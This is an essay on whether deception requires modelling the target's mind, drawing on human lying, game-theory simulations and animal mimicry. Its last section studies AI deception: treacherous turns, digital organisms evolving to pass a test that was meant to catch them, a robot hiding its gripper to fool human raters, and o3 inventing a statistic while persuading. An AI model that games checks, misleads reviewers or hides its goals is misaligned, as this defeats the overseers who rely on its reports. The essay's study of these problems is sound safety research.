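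But poor lie detection doesn't show that people are gullible. Someone may be unable to read a liar's face and still notice that his story doesn't fit the facts. The rarity of lies doesn't show gullibility either, since lies may be rare partly because people don't simply trust one another. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners would catch their lies. The paper is a reply to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who doubts that vigilance is so important.

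Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this more directly by asking people to learn supposed words of the Hopi language. Participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". When something distracted them from the word "false", they tended to remember the statement as true, as if they had believed it first and needed a further step to reject it. However, learning that a Monishna is not a star gave participants no useful information, so they had no reason to care. Uri Hasson and colleagues later repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and no longer found that people accepted them automatically.

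Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default could recognise when to become suspicious unless they were already watchful in some way. They compare this watchfulness to walking down a busy street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing. This is a good objection to the idea that listeners switch off all checks, but Levine could accept a low level of monitoring and still say that it seldom makes people consciously suspicious.

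On either view, a lie that fits what the listener already believes will probably be accepted, and one that clashes with those beliefs may prompt closer scrutiny. The views differ mostly on how big the clash has to be.

### The case for a model

Deceiving a wary target arguably requires a model of the target's mind. A story fails if it contradicts what the target has seen, can check or already suspects. These differ between targets, so a liar who ignores them can avoid a contradiction only by luck.

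Knowing what a listener believes also helps a speaker overcome the listener's doubts. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara tells Andy that their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy doubts it. Barbara then remarks that Steve has been going to New York a lot lately. Andy can accept this and draw the conclusion himself. Barbara is sincere, but a deceiver could do the same by choosing facts that would lead a particular listener to a false conclusion.

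People seem to adjust their lies to what others can check. Oesch describes a study of American online dating in which about 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women misstated at least one physical characteristic, such as height or weight. The discrepancies were generally small, whereas a date could easily have noticed a lie as large as an extra foot of height. But a person could learn to keep such lies small without thinking about any particular date's mind.

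### An alibi

Suppose Owen was supposed to be working from home on Thursday afternoon but went to an interview with a rival firm in the city centre. On Friday his manager, Nina, asks what he did. He can say he was at home all afternoon, or that he went out to see a dentist in the centre.

If Nina did not see him, she will believe the first story 95 per cent of the time. If she did see him, it is certain to fail. The dentist story is more awkward, because she may wonder why he didn't mention the appointment beforehand, but it works 70 per cent of the time whether she saw him or not. If *p* is the chance that she saw him, the chances of success are

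always "at home": 0.95(1 − p)

always "the dentist": 0.70

whichever fits what she saw: 0.95(1 − p) + 0.70p

| Chance that Nina saw him | Always "at home" | Always "the dentist" | Whichever fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| 20% | 76% | 70% | 90% |
| 40% | 57% | 70% | 85% |
| 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle rows, knowing what Nina saw adds 14 or 15 percentage points to the better of the two fixed stories. It adds nothing when she certainly saw him or certainly didn't, because the knowledge helps only if it could change which story he tells.

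Owen might get a clue to what Nina knows from a casual remark. If she complains about the queue at a bakery on Thursday, and he knows that the bakery is opposite the rival's office, he can work out that she may have seen him go into the office. He can do this even if he has never lost out because of a bakery before. A liar who follows rules could also react to remarks, but only to ones like those that have mattered in the past.

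However, Owen could tell the dentist story effectively without thinking about Nina. The story follows a rule that an experienced liar could learn by getting caught, which is to admit everything somebody might have seen and lie only about the reason. A wary listener therefore makes it useful, but not necessary, for Owen to track what the listener knows.

Deceiving Nina is harder if she is suspicious. She may have seen Owen and be asking only to find out whether he will lie. To work this out in full, Owen has to consider that she may know where he was and believe that he doesn't know she knows, which is third-order attribution. This reasoning may lead him to confess, but so could a simple suspicion that she saw him. If she asks follow-up questions, he also has to keep the rest of his story consistent, which many young children fail to do after a successful denial.

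### What each extra order is worth

Thinking about what Nina thinks may be useful, and thinking about what she thinks Owen thinks may be more useful still. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) used competing simulated players to test where the benefit of adding further levels stops. The players told no lies, but each had to anticipate an opponent who was trying to anticipate it.

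Three of the four games were versions of rock-paper-scissors. One was the standard three-move game. The other two had five moves, with each move losing to exactly one other in the first version and to two others in the second. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids one in each of five rounds, and the higher bid wins. Players can use each token only once, so a player who bids the 5 early is weaker later.

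A zero-order player attributes no thoughts to its opponent and expects her to repeat what she has done before. If she has mostly played paper, it plays scissors. A first-order player considers what its own past moves lead her to expect. If it has mostly played paper itself, it expects her to play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order player also considers what she thinks it expects. If she has mostly played paper, she may play rock because she thinks it will play scissors, in which case it should play paper.

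The players did not know how sophisticated their opponents were. Each kept a level of confidence, *c*, in the predictions from each order of theory of mind above zero, and updated it after every round:

after a correct prediction: c becomes (1 − λ)c + λ

after a wrong one: c becomes (1 − λ)c

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how fast the player learns. With λ at 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. The player did not raise its confidence in a higher order if a lower order had made the same correct prediction, which kept it from overestimating its opponent.

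First-order players clearly beat zero-order players, and second-order players beat first-order players by a slightly smaller margin. In standard rock-paper-scissors, a first-order player won more than it lost as long as its learning speed was above about 0.1. Third-order players had only a slight advantage over second-order ones. In Limited Bidding, where scores ranged from −1 to 1, third-order players averaged more than 0.1 only against opponents that did not learn. A fourth order added almost nothing.

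De Weerd and colleagues had not expected the gains to level off so soon, and giving the players more moves did not change the pattern. In their explanation, a second-order opponent facing a third-order player loses confidence in all its predictions because none of them work, and falls back on zero-order play. When the third-order player adapts to this, the opponent's predictions start working again. The opponent therefore keeps changing its strategy, which makes it hard to predict. All the players also did worse in the game where each move loses to two others, since an opponent with two equally good replies is less predictable.

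A similar pattern appeared when simulated agents traded with one another. In *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), first-order theory of mind helped agents offer better trades, second-order theory of mind helped them allow for rival offers, and higher orders brought diminishing returns.

These results support the claim that modelling a wary opponent helps, but not that it is always the best use of a limited brain. In simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, players gained more from remembering their opponents' past moves than from modelling their thoughts. Theory of mind offered an advantage beyond memory only in more complex games such as Limited Bidding. A player who chose at random would also have broken even against any of these players, just as someone can by bluffing at the equilibrium rate without studying the opponent. And the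 simulated players predicted their opponents by imagining themselves in the same position, which works better when everyone thinks alike than it would among people.

How many orders of theory of mind a deceiver needs depends partly on the target. When people in one experiment searched for an object hidden in one of four boxes, they tended to avoid the box that stood out, apparently because they thought a hider would expect them to look there. But *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* reports that people playing strategic games do not spontaneously use higher orders, even when this would benefit them greatly. A deceiver may not need high-order theory of mind to reason one order above such a target.

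### When a lie is too clever

A deceiver can also be too many steps ahead. Top and colleagues have worked out a formal logic of lying in which everyone has a limit on how many times they can switch from one person's point of view to another's. They write B_i^m φ for "agent *i*, reasoning at order *m*, believes φ". One of their axioms is

B_i^m B_j^l ⊥, where j is a different agent and l is at least m

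The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The axiom means that someone reasoning at order *m* can't make sense of another person who reasons at the same order or a higher one, and so treats that person as believing anything. Someone reasoning at order zero treats everyone else this way.

Suppose Amy knows there are biscuits in the tin and wants to keep Ben away from them. She tells him, "I don't believe there are biscuits in the tin." Ben trusts her, but he is a zero-order reasoner, who can think about tins and biscuits but not about what Amy believes. In an example from Top and his co-authors, such a listener ignores the statement and remains as uncertain about the facts as before. The lie fails because Ben can't reason about Amy's beliefs, even though he isn't wary. "There are no biscuits in the tin" would have been a better choice, since it mentions nobody's beliefs.

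The result depends on how people treat statements that are too complex for them. Top and his co-authors also consider listeners who drop the part they can't follow. If Amy said "I believe the tin is empty", such a listener would hear "the tin is empty", and her lie could succeed. The researchers recommend experiments on how adults reason about such statements. Until those are done, the logic shows what would follow from certain limits on theory of mind, but not how often real lies fail this way.

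Top and his co-authors write that successful lies require theory of mind. Their evidence is that children who lie better also do better on theory-of-mind tasks, which supports the weaker claim that theory of mind helps.

### Eggs that pass inspection

Natural selection can also produce deception that works on a wary target. A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood, and many reed warblers reject eggs that look different from their own. They are much less strict about the chick, which they feed as it begs like a whole nestful. Cuckoos that use reed warblers' nests lay speckled, greenish eggs that closely resemble the warblers'. Dunnocks, by contrast, rarely reject anything, and the cuckoo eggs in their nests are speckled and look nothing like their own plain blue ones.

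Wary hosts can make cuckoo eggs match their own more closely over generations, without any cuckoo knowing what a warbler looks for. Suppose one cuckoo in ten lays a closely matching egg, daughters lay the same kind of egg as their mothers, and hosts reject 20 per cent of close matches and 80 per cent of poor ones. A matching egg is then four times as likely to survive as a poor match, so the odds of a match, which start at 1 to 9, multiply by four in each generation. The share of matching eggs rises from 10 per cent to 31, then 64, then 88. If the hosts become stricter and reject 95 per cent of poor matches, the share reaches 64 per cent after one generation instead of two.

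The colour of a cuckoo's egg exploits what reed warblers have in common, however, rather than what a particular pair knows. In the 1980s Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke found that reed warblers were more likely to reject an odd egg if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo at the nest. A cuckoo that kept track of which hosts had seen her could choose another nest, but she can't change the colour of her egg to suit them.

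Acting on suspicion is too dangerous for some wary targets. Oesch describes how male topi antelopes snort as if they had seen a predator when receptive females are about to leave their territory. A female that ignores a real alarm could be killed, so she may do best to heed the signal even if it is often false, like an intruder facing a mantis shrimp's threat. A male can exploit this without knowing how suspicious any female is.

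### Deception that survives by being rare

Another way to beat a wary target is to be so uncommon that it has little practice. McNally and Jackson modelled this with a population of three types. Conditional cooperators help others at a cost *c*, which brings the recipient a benefit *b*, but try not to help those who don't help in return. Honest defectors never help anyone and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay a cost *d* to conceal this. Cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector with probability *s*. A deceiver's concealment works with probability *q*, so cooperators help deceivers with probability

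r = q + s − qs

If x is the share of cooperators, the average gains per round are

deceivers: b × r × x − d

honest defectors: b × s × x

When *q* is fixed, deceivers never last. When b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2, d = 0.2 and concealment works 80 per cent of the time, a rare deceiver among cooperators earns 1.06 a round and the cooperators earn 1. Deceivers take over, but then there is nobody left to deceive, and honest defectors, who lose no payoff to concealment, replace them. If concealment works only half the time, a deceiver earns 0.7 and can't spread.

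The result is different if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common, for instance by learning from experience. McNally and Jackson let *q* equal the share of the population who are not deceivers. With the same costs and benefits, the population can then settle at about 68 per cent cooperators and 32 per cent deceivers. Both get a payoff of about 0.56 a round, while an honest defector would get only about 0.2. If there were more deceivers, cooperators would catch them more often, and if there were fewer, deceiving would bring a higher payoff.

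These formulas don't include what a deceiver knows about anyone, but the model also leaves open how deceivers conceal what they do. McNally and Jackson mention, for example, waiting until nobody is looking, which could depend on tracking what others see or just on following a rule about distance, as the macaques seemed to do. The model therefore explains how deception can still benefit deceivers when targets are wary, but it doesn't establish which abilities deception requires.

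Their comparison of primate species linked deception to cooperation, as the model predicted. The link held when they counted only free-ranging animals. But the comparison can't show that deception persists because it is rare, since they did not measure whether targets get better at detecting it as it becomes more common. The model also predicts more deception where individuals give up more to cooperate, but nobody had tested this.

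### Which targets make a model worthwhile

A model is most useful when targets differ in what they know and the deceiver can find out how. Reed warblers in one population may all look for similar faults in an egg, so one good forgery will work in many nests. What Nina knows depends on which street she walked down on Thursday, so Owen can't rely on a standard excuse. If she couldn't have known anything that other managers didn't, he could use whatever excuse had worked on them.

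Repeating a trick is risky when the target has a good memory. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to the alarm calls of an individual that has given a series of false ones. Sperber and colleagues point out that the monkeys may just be treating that individual's calls as noise, but either way the caller can no longer fool them with alarm calls. People remember both the story and who told it. If Owen uses the dentist story again next month, he has to remember what he told Nina about his teeth. This requires him to track what she has heard, though not necessarily to think about false beliefs.

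When targets talk to one another, a liar has to consider what each could learn from the rest, and avoid telling any two of them different things. Suppose Nina compares notes with four colleagues, and each of the five had an independent one-in-five chance of seeing Owen. The chance that none of them did is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so his claim to have been at home now works only 31 per cent of the time. Choosing the story that fits what they collectively know would work 78 per cent of the time. That improves on always saying "at home" by much more than it did when he had only Nina to deceive, but it beats always saying "the dentist" by just 8 points. As a group comes closer to knowing everything, the liar gains less from finding out who knows what and more from telling a story that would work even if they all knew.

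Finally, a model of the target's mind matters more when the deceiver can't try again. A line of cuckoos can lose most of its eggs for several generations and still end up with a better match, and a fraudster can move on to the next name on the list. But Owen has to choose a story before he learns how Nina will react, and if he says he was at home and she saw him in town, she is unlikely to believe him about the dentist.

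## Would an AI system kept from learning about people be unable to deceive them?

When Owen invents his dentist's appointment, he draws on a lifetime of dealing with people. He knows that employees need time off for dental care and that managers seldom ask for proof. An AI system trained only on physics problems would know none of this. Even if training gave it a goal its developers would object to, it might not know how to hide that goal from them. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed building advanced systems that learn as little as possible about people.

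### Kumar and Garrabrant's argument

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. A human model is any representation inside an AI system of human preferences, judgement or behaviour. Their argument about deception goes roughly like this:

1. People check an AI system's work by whether it looks good to them, and work can look good without being good.
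2. A system that models people can fit its work to their judgement, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the work is good.
3. A model of people would also help a system to hide its activities or manipulate its developers, because it could infer which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react. Such things are "much easier" with a good psychological model.
4. Developers make mistakes, and a system that models people accurately is very close "in design space" to one that uses the model to manipulate them.
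5. Researchers should therefore put more effort into safe AI that does not depend on human models.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its public transport. One in ten of the designs the system might produce is good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they approve 10 per cent of the bad designs, so half of all approved designs are good. If it has learned what the reviewers like, they might approve 60 per cent of the bad designs, so only one in seven approved designs would be good.

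Kumar and Garrabrant concede that keeping a system ignorant of people does not solve this problem completely. Reviewers who find a flaw will have the system changed and try again, which favours versions whose flaws they miss. If every version is flawed and reviewers miss the flaw one time in twenty, the chance that they will have approved a flawed version by the twentieth attempt is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

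Developers who redesign a system until they approve of it may select a version that deceives them, even if that version has no information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure towards deception is weaker than the pressure on a system that consults a model of humans as it works, because developers redesign a system less often than it could consult the model.

### The stronger claim

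Saying that human models make deception "much easier" is a weaker claim than saying that a system without them would be unable to deceive. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a premise that could support the stronger claim: to induce false beliefs intentionally, an agent must understand that others can hold them. But that premise covers only intentional deception, and a dangerous design can mislead reviewers without any such intention.

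In February 2021, Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah was more sceptical than Garrabrant about avoiding human models, but he set out the argument that doing so would be safe. On this argument, an AI system that worked only on science and engineering could not successfully carry out a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly, because that requires a model of people. Shah mostly accepted this for systems somewhat more capable than people. But a far more capable system with its own goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it might learn quickly.

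Shah also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, so a system for sales would model them far more than one for physics. Garrabrant replied that safety methods can introduce human models too. If people judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answers are right, it can learn about people from their judgements. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before. Both recognised that without judgements of its reasoning, the system might reach its answers in ways people cannot follow. Shah still preferred human oversight. Garrabrant thought avoiding human models was unlikely to work, but was pessimistic enough about the alternatives to want researchers to study it.

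### How close is modelling to manipulating?

One published reply to the essay argues that believing the two are close in design space is like magical thinking. It gives the example of a data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes the police will solve, so that detectives can concentrate on those. Nobody would object that this model is too close to a program that tries to commit the perfect crime.

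The objection works for this program, which produces probabilities and takes no actions. A bug would make the probabilities wrong, but it would not make the program commit a crime. A system that makes plans and carries them out is different, because a prediction of which crimes go unsolved is what it would need to plan such a crime.

By 2021 Garrabrant had also come to think of closeness mainly as how hard it is for observers to tell two systems apart. Someone examining the internal workings of a physics system might be able to see that it had started thinking about people. It would be much harder to see whether a system that is supposed to think about people was doing so to help them or to manipulate them. The police example does not answer this version of the argument, but a check for thoughts about people would miss any deception that happens without such thoughts.

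### Four routes without a model

The moths, poker players, drongos and call-centre workers each had a way to mislead others without modelling their minds. An AI system could use the same four methods, and withholding human data affects each differently.

| Route | What the system needs | Does withholding human data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Many versions, and a test that keeps some and discards others | No |
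| Equilibrium play | Known moves and payoffs, and many practice games, which it can play against itself | Not within the game |
| Feedback | Repeated contact with the target and a signal of success | Only if people's reactions are withheld too |
| Inherited scripts | Misleading material that somebody else wrote | Yes, unless a user supplies the script |

Selection led simulated robots to conceal their food without a model of their rivals, and it can also defeat a researcher's test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. Ofria wanted to prevent mutations that made the organisms copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first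 but later began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs, and they stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs.

Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster than its ancestors in the normal environment. Ofria finally stopped this by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

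No organism had any data about Ofria, but his test still shaped their behaviour. However, the target was an automatic measurement, and a person might have found it odd that an organism never copied itself. On the other hand, a collection like this can include only the tricks that researchers eventually discovered.

Training on human feedback can produce tricks that work on people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people watch pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and choose the one closer to what they want. One part of the system learns to predict their choices, and the robot is trained to do what that part scores highly. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines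 to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

This system did contain a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, since it predicted people's choices. But it did not need a theory of mind, because it could learn which pictures people preferred without representing what they saw or believed. Keeping books and videos from it would not have prevented the trick. Its developers would also have had to withhold the human judgements, and even then they could have favoured a misleading version by rejecting versions whose faults they noticed.

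Equilibrium play can deceive people in fewer situations. Poker programs learned to bluff through self-play, and a program could presumably learn to bid misleadingly in auctions the same way and then fool human bidders, as long as the rules specified the possible bids and the value of winning. Outside such games, a system kept from learning about people would have no information about what they can do or what they want, so it could not work out the equilibrium.

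Withholding human data is most effective at preventing deception that a system would copy from its training data. A system trained on internet text has encountered many excuses, advertisements and frauds, and it can reproduce a persuasive line without representing why the line works, like a worker reading out a sales script. A system that had never encountered human language would have no such lines to repeat, although someone who wanted to use it for fraud could still give it one.

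Keeping human data out completely is also hard. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even puzzle-solving tasks carry some information about the people who designed the puzzles. A system that designs public transport would presumably need to know when and where people travel. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

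These routes are good evidence against the stronger claim, because withholding human data does not reliably remove three of them. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that modelling the target's mind makes deception easier. Selection and feedback need repeated attempts, so a system with only one chance to mislead a wary reviewer would be in Owen's position.

Experiments with language models provide some direct evidence that a model of the target helps. In *ToMAP* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to persuade other language models by rewarding successful arguments. Adding components that estimated the other model's views made it 26 per cent more persuasive than training with rewards alone. The improvement appeared in 13 of 18 settings. However, the targets were not people, and people turned out to be persuadable in other ways.

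### Persuading people without asking what they want

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether a language model can persuade a target without finding out what that target knows and wants. They used o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before answering.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example about school lunches. Nine facts describe how the proposals affect three things, such as the school's budget, the pupils' choice of food and animal welfare. The persuader knows all nine facts and the target lacks four of them. The target at first prefers one proposal and would prefer a second if it knew all nine facts. The persuader wants it to choose the third, which the target will do only if it learns two particular missing facts and not the other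 two.

A persuader who picked *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, would succeed with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both useful facts then come up. The result is highest when *n* is 6, at only 7.5 per cent.

The target in the first experiment was a bot that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Persuaders could see what the bot knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask in the "hidden" condition. The second experiment replaced the bot with people playing assigned roles, who could earn a bonus for choosing well by their roles' values. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how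 often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked the bot about them 4.7 times per game on average and disclosed 5.3 facts, whereas human persuaders asked 6.1 times and disclosed 2.5. When this information was revealed, o3 did much better than people, so it could evidently use it to work out which facts to disclose.

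With human targets in assigned roles, o3 asked even fewer questions in the hidden condition, about 0.4 per game, but persuaded 51 per cent of them, compared with only 6 per cent when the target was the bot. Human persuaders succeeded 34 per cent of the time, but the difference between them and o3 could be due to chance. To find out why human targets were easier to persuade, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen given the facts disclosed in the same conversations. It would have accepted o3's proposal only 2 per cent of the time.

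The difference arose partly because the bot kept to its first preference when two proposals were equally good by its values, while people could switch to please the persuader. People also volunteered information about what they knew and wanted. But that can't explain the whole difference, since facts chosen to suit the target's values should have convinced the bot as well. Moore and colleagues think persuaders also used rhetoric or changed what people cared about.

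In one conversation about school lunches, o3 told its target that offering more options would waste 15 to 20 per cent of the food, a figure that does not appear in the scenario. The target had first favoured another proposal but switched to the one o3 was arguing for. An argument like this could work on many people who care about cost, so o3 did not need much information about this particular target.

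Persuasion of this kind is not always deception, and it did not usually leave the targets worse off. In 61 per cent of games in the second experiment, people made the same choice the bot would have made. In another 20 per cent their choice was different but equally good by their assigned values, and in the remaining 19 per cent it was better.

The results with human targets are also less certain than those with the bot. The game works as designed only if the target starts out with the expected preference, so the researchers excluded the games where the target didn't, which were 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. In the third, o3's 43 per cent comes from 23 games and its 94 per cent from 18. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3 was significantly more persuasive than people in the hidden condition too, but revealing the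 target's views no longer made a significant difference to o3's persuasiveness.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates certain situations with certain arguments, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause someone's choices. They say its failure with the bot could also have other explanations, including weak planning over several steps, trouble keeping track of information and poor adjustment to a target that does not cooperate as people do. The program that classified the persuaders' messages also made some mistakes.

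Whichever explanation is right, o3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. It may have known little about a particular target, but it had plenty of material on what people say about school lunches and which arguments they find convincing. The experiments therefore separate persuasion from planning about a particular mind, but not from general knowledge of people. A system kept from learning about people would lack that general knowledge too, so o3's success does not show that such a system could persuade anyone.

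### Do newer models still fail to ask?

The failure to ask questions may be easy to correct. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had already tested o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, with the same bot. In the hidden condition, o1-preview succeeded in about 20 per cent of games with the standard instructions and in 60 per cent after seeing an example of a successful game. It succeeded in 80 per cent when its only options on each turn were to ask a question or disclose a fact. The researchers ran only 20 games of each variant, but differences this large suggest that o1-preview could use information about a target's mind and mostly failed to look for it.

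Later models do well at related tasks. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the story of Sally and Anne into a planning problem. A model had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To make Sally believe that the ball was still in the basket, it could send her out before moving the ball. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 350 of 440 false-belief tasks and did better than the human participants. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 209. Creating false beliefs was harder for both models and people than creating true ones, because it requires keeping something from the character.

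In this test, GPT-5 was given its goal and the characters went wherever it sent them, so the result does not show that it would try to deceive anyone on its own or that it could handle people who refused to leave the room. But language models can now plan how to create a false belief.

Results are more mixed in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), which gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly when one or both copies knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models did poorly whenever either copy didn't know the other's profession, often because they treated their own knowledge as shared. The task calls for cooperation,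 but a deceiver also needs to keep its own knowledge separate from its target's.

All these models learned from human text, so better scores cannot show what a system trained without it could do. Researchers could test that by training systems entirely in a computer-generated world and having them design something people can inspect, such as a bridge. In one group, they would adjust a system whenever human reviewers rejected its design, and in the other, whenever a simulated load test found its bridge unsafe. If the first group came to produce more bridges that looked sound to reviewers but failed the load test, the rejections would have taught those systems to mislead reviewers.
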